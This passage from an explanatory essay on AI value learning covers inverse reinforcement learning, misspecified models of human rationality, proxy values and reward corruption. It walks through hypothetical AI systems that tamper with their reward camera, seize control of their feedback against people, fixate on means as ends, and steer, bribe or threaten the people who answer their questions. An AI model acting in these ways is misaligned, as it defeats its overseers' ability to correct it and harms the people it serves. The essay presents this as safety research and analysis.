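Suppose the owner's real β is 0.02 but the robot assumes 0.1. The robot expects to gain about 3.8 by asking and then obeying, before deducting anything for the interruption. It actually loses about 0.95 on average, so it would do better to leave the hedge alone without asking. The opposite error does less harm. A robot that assumes 0.02 when the real figure is 0.1 leaves the hedge alone after one "cut" reply, but cuts it after a second, independent one, which raises the probability of A to 78%.

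Ghosal and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is general. If a person never makes mistakes, the true utility function is always among those that fit the choices best, whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true utility function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the hedge example, if B is true and the owner mistakenly replies "cut", a robot that assumes a β of 0.5 gives that reply a probability of three in ten million under B, and so nearly rules B out. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low. Some researchers instead limit the damage by assuming that people follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random. No single choice between two options can then change the odds by more than a factor of 19.

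The robot cannot learn β from the owner's choices alone, because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Somebody who cares a great deal about the hedge but answers carelessly makes the same choices as somebody who cares little and answers carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that learning β requires a calibration task in which the utilities are known. Ghosal and colleagues set people such a task by telling them what to aim for and measuring how often they miss. This works if people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as they pursue their own.

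Using β to model mistakes also treats them all as random noise, although many human mistakes lean in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A model of noisy choice can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. An AI that assumes people overvalue the present might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

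An AI can learn more from a biased choice than from a rational one if it knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) has an example in which a person can pursue one of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the AI can't tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

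### How accurate does the observation model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that every realistic observation model will be somewhat wrong. The important question is then whether a small error in the model leads to small or large errors in the inferred values.

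Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that one can construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred utility function. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred values grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions describe real people, improvements in psychology that make the human model more accurate also make value learning safer.

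Skalse and Abate doubt that they do. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they object that Hong and colleagues assume a single utility function fits the data best, which is usually false. They add that many of the results need a mathematical condition that nobody has shown to hold in typical cases. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. By that measure, a utility function with every number divided by a million is very close to its own negative, even though the two rank all courses of action in opposite orders.

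Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two utility functions rank all policies in the same order, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. They then ask when an assumed model *f* is still good enough if the data come from a different model *g*. The main requirement is that if *f* applied to one utility function gives the same behaviour as *g* applied to another, the two functions must lie within a set distance of each other. Under this stricter test, they find that very mild errors in the observation model can lead to very large errors in the inferred values. These results are compatible with the reassuring ones because the two sets rest on different conditions, but the conditions for the reassuring results are harder to check.

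### Behaviour that fits every utility function

Without further assumptions, an AI cannot avoid these errors by learning the observation model along with the values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even of an AI that can already predict everything a person will ever do.

They divide a person into two parts. *R* is what the person wants, and the *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the resulting policy π. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π, that is, if the planner produces exactly the observed policy from those wants.

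Suppose an owner puts the toys back on the rug every evening. This behaviour fits an owner who wants the toys on the rug and acts rationally. It also fits an owner who wants them in the cupboard but always does whatever least serves their own values, and an owner who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that ends with toys on the rug. The robot should leave the toys out if the owner is rational and put them away if the owner is anti-rational. If the owner wants nothing, the robot's choice makes no difference.

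Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Using a theorem about corrupted reward signals, they add that whatever the AI does next, there is some *R* on which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

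In Bayesian terms, the observation model for values alone is a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The left side can't be computed without *P(p)*, a prior over how people turn wants into actions. The natural candidate is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It works well in science, where it helps rule out contrived explanations that fit the data.

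It does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding an instruction to apply *p* to *R* turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But starting from the policy, a few lines of code are enough to build a pair in which the person wants nothing and just follows π. A few more build a pair in which the person is perfectly rational and values each action in π for its own sake, which would mean that an owner who trips over the toys wanted to trip. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

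The pair that we would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it has to record how biased the person is and in which situations. For example, experimenters have found that showing people irrelevant digits changes what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds about it. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, since proving it would require a definition of "reasonable" that nobody has. They do prove that reversing both parts of a pair, to (−*p*, −*R*), leaves its length almost unchanged, so favouring simpler pairs cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

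If the correct pair needs 100 more bits than an absurd one, a simplicity prior like AIXI's makes it about 10³⁰ times less probable at the start. Both pairs predict every action perfectly, so observing more actions will not change that ratio. One could choose a programming language in which the correct pair is short, but that would require already knowing which pair is correct. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help either.

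Ambiguity about a person's values is less of a problem when the person is known to be rational, because observing them in many environments can distinguish between hypotheses that fit their behaviour equally well in one. More environments may not help if the person's rationality is also unknown, since the way they turn values into actions can depart from rationality as much in new environments as in old ones.

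### Putting the missing assumptions in

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose building a small number of them into the AI by hand.

One possibility is to examine how the person makes decisions internally. In one example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, but he is betting as if his is stronger. She calls. Her call could mean that she wants to win money and is judging by her cards, or that she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and is judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the line that decides her move uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. We would still have to assume that the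 variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

A recent version of the approach relies on a language model to recognise mistakes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the single β used in training reward models with a separate one for each human judgement. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the judgement, and the formula

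$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

turns that estimate into a weight, where θ sets the threshold and *k* the steepness. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, a judgement with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The training then largely ignores the second judgement. Horter and colleagues state openly that they assume people have true preferences which bias can hide. The language model supplies the normative assumption, because it has to decide which judgements are errors and which are simply preferences. This is fairly safe for mistakes in probability, which have a correct answer. It is much less safe for a judgement such as preferring a smaller treat today to a larger one next week.

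Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data, using assumptions weak enough to allow many kinds of bias. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the AI knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person is close to rational. They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. They measured success by the share of the maximum possible reward an AI would earn by acting on the values it had inferred.

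Assuming perfect rationality earned 67.0% on average, and assuming noisy choice earned 79.7%. Learning the biases from tasks with known goals earned 89.5%. With no known goals, starting from a rational planner and then adjusting it to the data earned 86.4%. When Shah and colleagues removed the rational starting point, the same method earned only 2.6%, but it predicted behaviour better. For rational agents in new layouts, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that began from rationality. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the version that predicted behaviour better had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted.

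Most of the performance in that case came from assuming near-rationality, and learning the biases improved on it. But to learn them, Shah and colleagues had to use a neural network that only approximates planning, which lowers performance. For rational agents, an exact planner earned 98.1% and the network about 87%. They concluded that AI systems will need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

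Another proposal is for the AI to infer further values from those it has already inferred. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that people care about far more than their behaviour ever shows. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met the cousin or seen how the cousin reacts to scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. An AI could make similar inferences if it represented why people value things. In his scheme, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values. If having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and she believes a vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, the vaccine is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her, even if she gets nothing else from it.

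A plain utility function would list a value for a flu vaccine and a value for being free of flu without recording that the second explains the first. Sotala (2016) makes a similar complaint in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, using an example from American law, which once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. An AI that knew people endorsed the old rule but not why could not have worked out that they would accept the new one.

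This would greatly reduce the number of values an AI has to learn from direct evidence, and it should extend to technologies and catastrophes that nobody has yet experienced. It does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because de Font-Reaulx's method still assumes near-rationality, though it uses that assumption much more widely. Each inference depends on people valuing what they believe will serve their other values. If Miriam were anti-rational, her trip to the clinic would be evidence that she wanted the flu.

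### If there is no utility function to find

All of this assumes that there is a true utility function to learn. A familiar objection is that people's choices violate the axioms of utility theory, so no consistent utility function describes them, but Sotala considers this far from the most serious problem. A person addicted to a drug may want it and also want not to want it. In one experiment, children get the treats on whichever tray they do not point at, and three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their choices would rank fewer treats above more. It would also not explain how values change. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts covering the kinds of situation a person has found rewarding in the past, and that feelings attached to those concepts guide the person's choices. A value learner built on this idea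 would study how people form concepts and emotions as well as what they choose.

In a discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah suggests a way to define a person's "true" utility function. Suppose one could rank every possible sequence of actions from worst to best. Some utility function makes the top sequence optimal, and one could call that function the true one, however inconsistent the person is. This requires only that a ranking exists. A commenter replies that this definition is as obscure as the original, because ranking the sequences would involve many difficult judgements, and there may be no standard beyond our own judgement for whether we made them correctly. Shah grants that he is assuming there is some best way to make them. Participants also point out that the order in which a person hears two convincing moral arguments may affect which goals they end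 up with.

Another option is to define "true" as the result of a procedure that the designers specify. An AI can be right or wrong about what such a procedure would produce, so it can have a probability distribution over the results. One participant suggests that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps with time to think and protection from manipulation. The AI would then learn the utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replies that this assumes people are not mistaken when they say how they want their lives to go. The participant agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about that himself.

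The choice of procedure can determine the answer. de Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it is nearly harmless. A value learner should help the smoker get cigarettes if "true" values are what the smoker wants now, but not if they are what the smoker would want with accurate beliefs. With enough evidence, it could become confident about the answer under either definition, but it could not learn from observing the smoker which definition its designers ought to have chosen.

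## Would the learned values settle on a proxy anyway?

Even if the designers had defined "true" values and could measure them without error, a value learner could still end up pursuing something else. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They conclude that the agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message is about.

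### The magic box

Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box whose display always shows exactly how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and an AI receives the number as its reward. Nobody can give the AI a ready-made model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the number.

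At least two hypotheses explain that experience equally well. In what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, so the AI has to improve the world to raise it. In the *proximal* model, the reward is the number the camera records. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always been the same.

A value learner that treats the number as evidence faces the same ambiguity about its designers. They may want the world to be good, or they may want the camera to see a high number. Each past observation was as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so every likelihood ratio is 1, and after *n* observations

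$$\frac{P(\text{proxy}\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}{P(\text{true}\mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}=\frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{true})}\times 1^n$$

If the proxy and the intended values predict the observations equally well, the observations don't change the odds between them. Suppose the prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the proxy takes 3 fewer bits than the intended values. The proxy then starts with odds of 8 to 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, the proxy still has a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, after a million observations.

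A lead of that size can decide what the AI does. Suppose the AI can either do honest work, which would bring both the world and the number to 0.6, or hold a card reading "1" in front of the lens and let the world go to ruin. The card scores 1 if the proxy is what matters and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.89, compared with 0.6 for the work. At even odds, the card's expected score would be only 0.5, and the AI would do the work. The AI chooses the card whenever the proxy's probability is above 60%, which takes a lead of about 0.6 bits. In this example, the designers would have to get the prior right to within a bit, and no later observation of the same sort would correct an error in it.

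### What the argument assumes

Cohen's argument about reward maximisers needs six assumptions, and he does not claim that they hold for every agent.

| Assumption | Where Cohen thinks it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that need no reasoning about the goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that he designed to violate this |
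| The proximal model is not far less plausible than the distal one at the outset | A chess program |
| Experiments are cheap | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward | An AI sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about rewards it gets before the room opens |
| An advanced agent can beat people in a contest for that control, if winning is possible | He considers this one fairly clear |

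The first four lead the agent to adopt the proximal model, and the last two lead it to act on that model in ways that harm people. In a popular account that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter extend the argument to any reinforcement learner that can intervene in its own feedback. They describe an agent that keeps using energy to protect its camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays.

Most of the dispute is about the prior probability of the proximal model. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet on which a computer simulates a chess game and evaluates the result. The program could also hardly test the longer hypothesis by making chess moves. But an AI that works in the wider world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so "the number the camera sees" takes very little extra description.

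An agent that considers both models plausible has a reason to test them, just as AIXI might test the ceiling camera with a photograph. If the agent puts a sheet of paper showing a different number between the box and the camera, the reward is certain to match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

The test is worthwhile only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an agent gives the proximal model one chance in a thousand. It receives a reward of 0.5 per turn, and covering the lens would raise this to 1 if the proximal model is right. The test uses up one turn's reward. The expected gain is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for each remaining turn, so the test is worthwhile if more than 1,000 turns remain. If the agent gave the proximal model one chance in a billion, it would need more than a billion turns.

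A value learner can instead take the test result as a reason to stop trusting the camera, as the cleaning robot could. The hypothesis that the designers want a good world then survives, but so does the hypothesis that they want the camera to record a high number, since people who wanted that could have built the same box and pointed the same camera at it. The value learner therefore keeps its odds of 8 to 1, while the reward maximiser becomes certain of the proxy. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent of either design may decide that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward, and that "no observation can refute that".

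One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could cover the lens themselves a few times and tell the AI that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell the AI through some signal, such as a button. The distal model stays as it was, and the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which takes a few more bits to describe. If the exception takes 3 bits, it cancels the proximal model's 8 to 1 lead. Pressing the same button a hundred more times would not help, because the rule already covers those cases, so the designers would need exceptions that no short rule captures. Cohen thinks that moves like this might let designers make the proximal model as complicated as they like, and would like to see people try it.

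Cohen and colleagues have concerns about inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy, even though it relies on human behaviour and involves no reward signal. Cohen explains in the interview that the AI receives recordings of human actions and must infer what the actions were for. On the distal reading, people were trying to do good things for themselves and avoid terrible harm. But all of those actions also entered human-like behaviour into the machine that houses the AI. If that was their purpose, the AI should seize the machine and keep such data flowing in. It cannot check which reading is right by watching people when nobody is recording them, because it sees only recordings.

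Cohen concedes that an AI might find the proximal reading less plausible here than for reward. That seems right, since almost nobody cooks dinner to create a data record. But the AI has to get this fact about human psychology from its prior, which is what the argument is about.

### When the raters make predictable mistakes

In the magic box, the evidence was perfect, so the proxy could at best fit it as well as the true values did. Human evidence contains mistakes, which can make the proxy fit better than the true values.

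A robot cleans a village hall. After each session, a rater looks at the hall from the doorway and labels it clean or dirty. Of 1,000 labels, 990 are correct. In the other 10 cases, the rater wrongly answered "clean" because the dust was behind the piano, out of sight. The robot compares two hypotheses about what the rater reports. Under the first, the rater reports whether the hall is clean, with random errors 1% of the time. Under the second, the rater reports whether the hall looks clean from the doorway, with random errors 0.1% of the time. The table gives the natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the labels.

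| Hypothesis | 990 correct labels | 10 wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall is clean | 990 ln 0.99 = −9.95 | 10 ln 0.01 = −46.05 | −56.00 |
| The hall looks clean to the rater | 990 ln 0.999 = −0.99 | 10 ln 0.999 = −0.01 | −1.00 |

The odds favour the proxy by 55 *nats*. A nat is a factor of about 2.72 in the odds and a bit is a factor of 2, so 55 nats is about 79 bits, or odds of roughly 8 × 10²³ to 1. The true hypothesis would have to be 79 bits simpler than the proxy to bring the odds to even.

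The proxy wins even though the true hypothesis is given the error rate that fits it best, which is 1% for 10 errors in 1,000 labels. If the proxy has to assume 1% as well, it still wins by 46 nats. Its lead depends on the pattern of the errors. If the hall had always looked exactly as clean as it was and the 10 wrong labels had been slips of the finger, the true hypothesis in the table would have beaten the proxy by 14 nats. Each label on which the rater misses the dust multiplies the odds in favour of the proxy by about 100. Collecting ten times as many labels of the same quality would increase the proxy's lead to about 550 nats.

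Some proxies are much worse than others. A hall that looks clean to a person in the doorway is usually clean. Cohen says something similar about an AI that maximises a person's reported satisfaction, which "would at least require a world that is pretty good". He worries more about proxies closer to the machine, and the 10 wrong labels support these proxies too. The hypothesis that the designers want the word "clean" in the robot's records fits all 1,000 labels, so it does about a nat better than the hypothesis about appearances.

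### Means learned as ends

A value learner can also acquire a proxy when its sensors work and nobody has missed any dust. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant watches her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

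Confusing the two can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues show that an AI that values each step a person takes towards a goal can fail to reach the goal. They use a model with three states, which can be pictured as a robot tending a garden. The robot spends most of its time waiting, and on each turn there is a 1% chance that the soil is ready for digging. A turn of digging is worth −1 to the owner. If the robot then moves on, it reaches a harvest worth 100, and the wait begins again. A full cycle takes 102 turns on average and yields 99, or about 0.97 per turn. The robot can also keep digging for ever, which yields −1 per turn, the worst average possible.

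Let *r* be the true utility of being in a state, and let *V* be its *value*, which also counts whatever the person expects to follow from it. Digging has a low *r*, but its *V* is about 97 higher than that of waiting, because the harvest comes next. Marklund and colleagues describe a learned function that mixes the two:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

With β = 0.05, the learned function gives digging about 3.9 and leaves the harvest at about 100. Digging for ever then scores 3.9 per turn, while the full cycle scores about 1.02, so a robot that optimises the learned function never stops digging. In this garden, a β just over 0.02 is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, the robot gets the worst possible average if the final reward is large enough and the wait for it is long enough.

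Marklund and colleagues also explain where the mixing comes from. The usual reward model assumes that people compare two clips by adding up how good each moment is, but people also care about where a clip ends. A clip that ends with a well-dug bed looks promising because a harvest is near. They prove that if people judge in this way, and each pair shows two single steps from the same starting point, then the standard method learns *V* itself from unlimited data, up to a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture. The observation model misdescribes why people choose as they do, and collecting more choices does not correct it.

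The evidence outside the model is thinner. In 2018, researchers used a learned reward function to train an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with compulsions such as constant handwashing. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to hold off for a minute, and a reward model fitted to transcripts may come to value these short successes. A cured patient leaves and provides no more, so the AI therapist could earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider would notice and patch this particular fault, that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. They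 expect the problem to carry over to cases that combine a goal one can rarely revisit with a step towards it that one can repeat at will.

### Values defined over the world

Bill Hibbard wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* partly in response to a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. An agent whose utility depends on its inputs will use the box. In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. This agent gains nothing by using the box, for the same reason that a cleaning robot that values the floor actually being clean gains nothing by covering its camera lens.

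This works if the agent's model is accurate and if the designers' descriptions of "hall" and "dirt" pick out the right parts of it. Hibbard accepted that these descriptions amount to prior assumptions about the environment. Finding the right parts is the pointers problem, which the previous section discussed.

Even then, the method excludes only proxies that depend solely on the agent's inputs. The camera, the rater's eyes and the word "clean" in a file are all parts of the world, so a good model of the world includes them. If a value learner's pool contains every function of the model's state, it therefore contains "the hall looks clean to the rater", which keeps its 79-bit lead. Digging is also part of the world, so Hibbard's change makes no difference to the gardening robot.

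### A better model of the rater

The true hypothesis fell behind the proxy in the village hall because 10 predictable mistakes counted as coincidences under it. Suppose the designers had told the robot in advance that the rater overlooks dust behind the piano four times out of five, and that other errors occur 0.1% of the time. Each of the 10 wrong labels would then have a probability of 0.8 under the true hypothesis instead of 0.01. The proxy's lead would fall from 55 nats to 2.2, or odds of about 9 to 1.

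The designers need to learn about the rater's mistakes from something other than the labels. If the robot can assume any pattern of mistakes, it can make every hypothesis fit the labels, which is the ambiguity between values and irrationality again. The designers could run an audit, in which somebody moves the piano in a few hundred halls and they compare what is behind it with what the rater said.

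The results of such an audit hold only while the rater keeps making the same mistakes. A more capable robot might leave dirt on top of the curtain rail, which the audit did not cover. The error model would then be wrong in the cases that the robot's own behaviour had produced.

Modelling the person can also help an AI distinguish means from ends. Marklund and Van Roy proposed in earlier work that people choose between clips based on what happens in each one plus the value of where it ends. An AI that assumed this could try to separate the two parts, but Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult. In the garden example, an error of 2% was enough to ruin the result.

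### Evidence from independent sources

Treating a signal only as evidence does not by itself protect an agent from a bad signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose *observed reward* may differ from the *true reward* in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

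If any sort of corruption is possible, no agent can do well in every case. Each combination of true reward and corruption has a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped and the corruption is reversed, so the agent observes the same numbers. The robot may suspect that the reading in the shower is false, but the reading for baking cakes could equally be the false one, in which case the robot should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann used this result in their argument about irrational people.

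Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. The agent can go anywhere and stay there, good states are common, and the agent knows that only a few states have false readings. Their Bayesian agent treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that looks best according to its prior. But its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state has the lowest true reward, its reading is false, and another state has the maximum. In that world, the agent stays in the wrong state for ever. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its loss per turn is 99% of the maximum possible. This is a worst case, and an agent with a well-founded prior might consider that world very improbable. Still, the theorem applies to almost every prior, and it shows that the agent cannot discover the mistake from its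 data.

The robot learns how good the shower is only while it stands in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. A person might evaluate a description of the robot in the shower, or the robot might read stories about how people live. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most *q* states give false readings, the agent can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, it takes a majority vote. If as many as 10 states may be corrupt, readings from 21 states are enough, since at least 11 of them are true. The agent's average loss per turn then shrinks to zero.

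The theorem requires somebody to guarantee either a safe state or a limit on the number of corrupt ones. It also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is observing from, not on what it is observing. Everitt and colleagues consider this natural for faulty sensors, but say that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for other assumptions. For example, dust behind the piano is hard for everybody to see, so errors about it depend on what is being observed.

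Suppose three raters in the village hall each miss the dust in 10 of every 1,000 sessions. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.3 sessions per 1,000. But if all three judge from the doorway, they will miss the same dust, and the majority will be wrong in 10. The designers would do better with one rater in the doorway, one who walks round with a torch and one who wipes the surfaces with a white cloth. Whenever the doorway rater answers "clean" and the other two answer "dirty", the robot also gets evidence against the hypothesis that the designers care about the view from the doorway.

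### Cases where the hypotheses disagree

Routine evidence is weak because the proxy and the true utility usually agree, but a value learner can look for the exceptions. Suppose the robot finds a hall that looks clean from the doorway but has dust behind the piano, and asks an inspector to check there. The inspector answers "dirty". This answer has a probability of 0.99 under the true hypothesis and 0.001 under the doorway hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 990. Eight such answers cancel the proxy's 55-nat lead, and a ninth puts the true hypothesis ahead by about 1,200 to 1. Nine well-chosen questions outweigh 1,000 routine labels. If the inspector checked halls at random, finding nine of these cases would take about 900 inspections.

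The same approach can separate Alice's two possible reasons for eating vegetables. A hundred more dinners of vegetables would not help, but one offer of ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables might. If Alice has a 90% chance of taking it when she cares about health and a 10% chance when she likes vegetables, her choice changes the odds by a factor of 9. This works only if she believes the ice cream is healthy. If she doesn't, she will choose vegetables whichever reason she has, and the assistant may wrongly conclude that she likes them.

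A disagreement can settle the matter only if some experiment reveals it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents that care about things they do not directly perceive, such as a donor in Dominica who pays to prevent malaria in Africa. If one state is better than another but the agent cannot tell them apart by any observation, it may have no way to learn which action is best. The post therefore limits rewards to those that depend on how the world would respond to the agent's actions. It proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight may see their colours perfectly and still not know which are heavier, but it can weigh one to find out.

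That theorem assumes that the designers have supplied a reward function. The robot knows that weight matters and has to find out which balls are heavy. A value learner may not know whether its designers care about weight or about what the scales display, and it cannot find out by weighing more balls.

Asking people goes further, but each question removes only the proxies that give the wrong answer to it. Nine inspections have made the doorway hypothesis very improbable, but "the hall looks clean to whoever inspects it most closely" and "the record says 'clean'" have both predicted every answer. Evidence against the first would require an inspector to report dirt that no inspector can find. An inspector could object to the second by explaining that the record is only a record, but the AI would receive that explanation as another entry in it. Cohen's original argument then applies unchanged,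 and only the prior can favour the intended value over these proxies. Better questions are still worthwhile, because fewer proxies survive them and a designer can try to make each survivor improbable in advance. The AI must also ask without steering the answers, since an agent that can influence its evidence may prefer the questions whose answers suit it.

### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

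In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to the picture of a machine that wants reward. A host of Hear This Idea put the point to Cohen with an analogy. Training may be closer to breeding dogs than to giving a dog treats until it wants treats, which is how we tend to imagine it. The breeder takes ten dogs from a litter, breeds from the one that does the task best and repeats this for generations. The dogs never learn that they are being selected, and the last ones may simply like doing the task.

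Cohen gave two answers. First, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must find out within each game what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with whatever it observes. Second, he doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without in some sense trying to. He accepts that a narrow system, such as a chess program, is different. He would say the program is convinced that reward comes from winning, while other people would say it just wants to win, and he thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing. His wording is a reminder that such a conviction needs an enormous bias towards one hypothesis.

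The hosts raised human evolution as a counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test a change only in real people. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in situations that have never occurred, and can quickly discard policies that miss an opportunity for reward. This makes reward-seeking more likely as training methods improve, but how far current methods have gone in that direction remains an open question.

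Turner's objection applies to systems whose goals are a by-product of training, which includes today's chatbots. Whether such a system pursues reward depends on what training happened to produce. The objection does not apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition, or to a value learner built to follow Dewey's rule. The 55 nats in the village hall follow from Bayes' rule and the observation model, regardless of what we say the agent wants. If developers instead trained a neural network to imitate a value learner, they could not assume that the network had the prior they wrote down, so its goals might be better or worse than the calculation suggests.

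The objection also doesn't apply to cases where an agent learns to treat a means as an end. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learned function gave high scores for being near the top of the ladder, and training strengthened the behaviour that kept the agent there. This didn't require the agent to want reward or know that reward existed.

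## Can the AI influence what it learns to value?

A value learner usually has to act before it has finished learning, and its actions can change what people tell it next. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes how an agent that learns by asking questions could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or prime them with hypothetical cases. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions. In a post, *Proper value learning through indifference*, he adds that the agent could choose the order in which it processes the evidence. He calls the result *motivated value selection*, meaning that the agent's present values partly determine its future ones.

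The motive to influence what it learns to value arises because some values are easier for an agent to satisfy than others. If the agent can end up with either of two utility functions, it will usually score higher with the easier one.

### An agent that prefers not to ask

Armstrong's main example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the hypothesis that favours it. It can also ask which hypothesis is right, and it will believe the answer.

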